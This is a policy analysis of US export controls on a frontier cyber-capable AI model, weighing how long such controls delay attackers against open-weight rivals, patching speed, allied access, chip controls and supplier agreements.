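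This statement is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no test of quality and no deadline for a decision. The word "generally" also allows exceptions, and Lutnick could say that keeping Mythos 5 from Russian military intelligence is a specific interest. But the statement gives members of Congress a good reason to ask whether Commerce has checked what foreigners can already download.

### The argument that a control on access only delays

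Critics of controls like the June order mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. A control keeps an ability from people only if nobody else supplies it to them.
2. Open-weight models match the best closed models within months.
3. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it.
4. So a control on access delays the spread of an ability but cannot prevent it.

*The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, made this argument in May, before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) repeated it in July in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, adding that foreign customers learn from such controls to avoid American AI. The argument is mostly sound, but it doesn't settle how long the delay lasts, whom it affects or whether it is worth having.

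A system can exist abroad and still be unavailable to most foreigners. 360 offers Tulongfeng only to Chinese partners, so even if it equalled Mythos, a ransomware gang in Eastern Europe could not buy it. An export control on Mythos would therefore still limit what that gang could do. It would limit the Chinese state much less, because Chinese agencies receive reports of security flaws from 360 and can run the best Chinese models themselves.

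Exclusion can also encourage people to build substitutes. Wang reports that Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, cited the exclusion of Chinese companies from Project Glasswing when he argued that China needed its own system. But 360 was already describing an earlier version of Tulongfeng in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the exclusion probably gave an existing project more urgency and a selling point.

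Open-weight models have caught up within months on short tasks and simulated networks, where AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months. In December AISI found that the gap had stayed about the same since July, while the open models had become more capable. Exploit development seems to be different. The newsletter article suggested that restricting Mythos would gain time if Mythos were ten times better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, but would be mostly symbolic if it were only 1.5 times better. Nobody had compared the two models at the time. CAISI later found Mythos Preview ahead by a factor of two on a set of hacking puzzles.

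A single factor is a poor guide, though. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, the leading US models finished about half of the browser exploits on average, and Kimi K3 finished none. That difference matters much more than average scores to an attacker who needs a finished exploit. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the delay in this skill was more than three months. It could be far longer, but establishing that would require testing Kimi K3.1 Pro and its successors on exploit writing.

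The leading models also improve while the open models catch up. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on the ranges, OpenAI had a model that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in every attempt. A government that always controlled the newest models could therefore keep outsiders several months behind indefinitely, even though each ability would eventually spread.

The value of a permanent lead depends on the target, and it grows as more defenders use the newest models to fix their flaws. A hospital that has left a well-known flaw open for three years is vulnerable to attackers with old models, and the NCSC reports that attackers already do well with cheap ones. A bank that has used the newest model to find and fix its flaws is safer, because an attacker with last spring's model will probably find fewer of the flaws that remain.

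How quickly foreign developers catch up may depend on their access to American models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, cutting off access would lengthen the gap, and critics could not treat 4 to 7 months as fixed. However, nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributed to that progress. A control would also have to stop illegal resellers, who have a strong incentive to ignore it.

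No one can recall published weights, and this is the strongest part of the argument. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". These measures could make Kimi K3.1 Pro harder for an American business to use, but they would have little effect on a criminal who has already downloaded it.

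Beijing could still stop the publication of future models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less sure. He notes that Xi Jinping praised open source in July but demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Fedasiuk is right, the delay for criminals could grow from months to years, but Chinese intelligence would still have the models.

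Graylin and Rosenwasser's point about trust concerns the drawbacks of a control. They note that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Foreign governments therefore have an alternative, but K2-Think came out in 2025, so the June order cannot have caused the decision to build it on Qwen. They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' own engineers out of their best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed export rule does not cover. Still, losing even a fifth of its engineers would be a serious problem for a laboratory.

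### What a delay of four to seven months could buy

AISI calls the gap "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar. Its value depends on how fast they fix things. Suppose that defenders know of a fixed stock of flaws and repair half of the remaining ones every h months. After t months, the share still open is

share open = 0.5^(t/h).

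Nobody has measured h for flaws found by Mythos-class models, so the rates below are assumptions:

| Assumed speed of repair | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining flaws every 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| Half of the remaining flaws every 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| Half every 3 months, after a first month with no repairs | 50% | 25% |

The speed of repair matters about as much as the length of the delay. Defenders working at the faster rate repair more in four months than those working at the slower rate do in seven.

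Published data on patching is thin. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* cites Anthropic's figure that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched in April. At a three-month half-life, defenders would fix the first 1% in little more than a day. Anthropic had presumably been collecting flaws for longer than that, which suggests that repairs start slowly. That would make sense, because somebody has to check and report each flaw before the software's maker can start on a patch. The last row of the table allows a month for this, but the right number could easily be two or three months.

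The April figure was taken at the start of the process, so it cannot show which half-life is more accurate. The Flowise project had fixed 5 of the 12 flaws it confirmed from 360's agents, but that also doesn't give a rate without knowing when it received the reports. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing, for a sample of the flaws Glasswing found, when a partner discovered each one, when the maker released a patch, and how many users had installed it a month later.

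How quickly users install patches probably matters most. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so publishing one can make unpatched computers less safe. This also helps attackers with weaker models, because working from a patch is easier than searching for an unknown flaw. If a phone maker releases a patch in month two and only half its customers have installed it by month eight, many phones will still be exposed when the open-weight models catch up.

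Some attacks get harder faster than the table shows. Taking over a modern browser often requires chaining several flaws, and fixing any one of them breaks that attack. If an attack needs three flaws and defenders repair them independently, the chance that all three are still open after seven months is 0.2³, or about 0.8%, at the faster repair rate and about 9% at the slower one. An attacker with many other flaws can build a new chain, so this helps most with well-maintained software that has few serious flaws left.

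Anthropic was already keeping the weights on its own servers, filtering Fable 5 and vetting the users of Mythos 5 before Commerce sent its letter, and those measures create most of the preparation time. The export control stops only the additional attackers who would have got past the filter or the vetting, and it helps only if defenders can keep working in the meantime. In June, defenders lost access to both models along with everyone else.

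### Why shutting out allied defenders costs Americans too

Suppose half of the flaws are in software that companies or volunteers outside the United States maintain. With the newest models, everyone repairs half of the remaining flaws every three months. Without them, the foreign maintainers take six months. These are again assumptions. After seven months, the share still open is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 45% ≈ 32%,

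compared with 20% if everyone had access. Excluding the foreign maintainers leaves more than half as many open flaws again, and many of those flaws are on American computers.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw early on in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers work from Canada. Anyone can read OpenBSD's source code, so an American with access to Mythos can search it and send the Canadians a report. Excluding foreign developers from the model is therefore less harmful for open-source software, although the Canadians would have to write and test the patch without it. Exclusion is a bigger problem for closed products. Only Samsung can easily search the private code that runs on its memory chips, and American data centres use a lot of memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

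Allies could use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, so the example assumes that repairs would slow rather than stop. But then Washington would be protecting its own supply chain by encouraging its allies to rely on Chinese models.

### What the alternatives can stop

| Measure | Hostile use of US-hosted models | Use of weights already published | Stronger foreign models in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all foreign access | Stops direct customers, but not all resellers | No effect | May slow distillation |
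| Vetted access for allies | Stops most unapproved users | No effect | May slow distillation |
| Chip controls | No effect | Little effect | Slows training |
| Developers withhold an ability | Stops it for every customer while safeguards hold | No effect | Makes that ability harder to copy, but not to rediscover |
| Agreement among suppliers | Depends on its terms | No effect | Could keep new weights unpublished |

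None of these measures does much about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Better patching would, and it would help against every other attacker as well.

**Vetted access for allies** would keep most of the protection of a ban while letting Samsung or a French bank repair its software. Macron pressed for broader access at the G7 summit, and Anthropic had wanted to expand Glasswing well before that. In April the White House opposed expanding it from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report discussed in *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*. Officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without slowing the government's own use. The objection did not last, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June.

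The concern about computing power is reasonable, but the government could address it by reserving capacity in its contract. Misuse is harder to deal with. A list of approved organisations, like the one of 26 June, avoids nationality checks, but somebody still has to judge cases like SK Telecom. Reddie's doubts about whether developers can monitor approved customers also apply here.

The House committee also recommends building an American open-weight alternative to the Chinese models, which would give allies a model nobody could switch off. If it were good at security work, attackers could use it too, and nobody could switch it off for them either, so the proposal would do more to reduce dependence on China than to prevent hacking.

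Chip controls affect the training of the next model. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that they "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier AI and give the United States time to build up supply among allies. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from August, calls computing power the deciding factor now that US and Chinese models are close, and says Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that US factories can produce.

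Critics doubt that the delay amounts to much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released competitive models because developers found more efficient methods. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) credits China's open publication of models with keeping its laboratories close to the frontier despite the shortage of computing power. Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They also report that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, to help Chinese chipmakers.

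A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. Efficiency gains also help both sides. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every d months, and American developers have k times as much computing power, the Chinese developers reach the same level later by

delay = d × log₂(k).

Assuming d = 8 months and k = 4, the delay is 16 months. More efficient methods bring the date forward for everyone, but the Chinese developers remain behind as long as k stays the same. The measured gap in cyber skills is much shorter than that, so either the assumptions overstate the delay or Chinese developers make up the difference in other ways, such as distillation or learning from published research.

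Chip controls do almost nothing to limit the use of a finished model. Running one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 24 large chips, far below the threshold in the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and a ransomware gang would probably be outside the rule's scope. Small specialised models need even fewer chips. According to an August article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Gaining time may be enough for cyber policy if defenders use it.

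Khawam (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are clearly not one, because anyone can download them. Advanced chips are a better candidate, because they are physical goods that few companies can make.

**Abilities that developers withhold.** On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and did not publish the methods or name the algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic announced a ban on all customers using Claude for code-breaking. Martin writes that this followed reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

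This kind of restriction avoids the main problem of the June order. Anthropic doesn't need to know whether a customer is Canadian, because it refuses Americans too, and everyone can keep using the model for other work. The restriction also keeps the withheld answers out of any data that a rival collects for distillation. But honest cryptographers, who test ciphers by trying to break them, lose a useful tool.

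Withholding fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. The two companies found their weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that a third company could do the same. By announcing their findings, they also told every other laboratory that there was something to find. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, they would arrive between April and July, leaving little time for companies that move more slowly. Those companies probably have more time than that, because AISI counts the lag from a closed model's release and the models in question were unreleased. AISI also measured hacking skill, which may spread at a different speed from mathematical skill.

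Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to enforce this kind of caution. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, in June he endorsed binding pre-release tests that would let the government block unsafe models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that he has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he suggested testing all powerful models. Anthropic sells closed models, so restrictions on open ones would help it commercially, but the technical point about recall is correct.

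Krell's criticism of the June order also applies when developers withhold a capability. He said that security teams use AI every day to find flaws in codebases. A developer that withholds this capability hurts defenders immediately, while attackers switch to Kimi. Breaking encryption is a better candidate for withholding because far fewer people need to do it in their daily work. Finished exploits fall in between, since defenders use them to prove that a flaw is real.

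**Agreements among suppliers.** The United States faced a similar problem after the Second World War. According to a history by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors, officials recognised that controls on exports to the Soviet Union would not work if other countries freely sold the same goods. Talks with allies led to CoCom, a committee through which Western countries coordinated their controls. Congress added pressure with a 1951 law that threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate.

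The House committee recommends working with allies on durable rules, and the Export Control Reform Act makes multilateral control official policy. An agreement with allies alone would cover Sakana and European developers such as Mistral, but not Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish the models that matter most here. CoCom could leave out the Soviet Union because the Soviets were the customer, but China is both the country Washington most wants to restrict and the main alternative supplier, so a useful agreement would have to include it.

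Ransomware gangs attack companies in both the United States and China, and neither government gains much by arming them. The two governments could agree to require developers to test large models for exploit-writing before publishing the weights, and to hold back models above a certain level of ability. Either government could check compliance fairly easily by downloading the published models and testing them. A promise not to use such models for espionage would be almost impossible to check, and neither government would be likely to make one.

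Agreeing on the level would be difficult. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that governments lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that a model that falls below a badly chosen level will spread worldwide. The results for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro illustrate the problem, since a level based only on exploit-writing scores might have let through a model that can take over a company network.

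American industry would also object. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. CEPA reports that OpenAI added its name days later. A rule limited to the few most capable models might face less resistance than a general ban.

The other obstacle is that export control agreements change slowly. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took about four years to exempt ordinary vulnerability research from their control on intrusion software. At the current gap between open-weight and closed models, open-weight models would catch up with at least six successive sets of leading closed models in that time. An agreement would therefore need a way to update its tests every few months, which no export control arrangement has managed.
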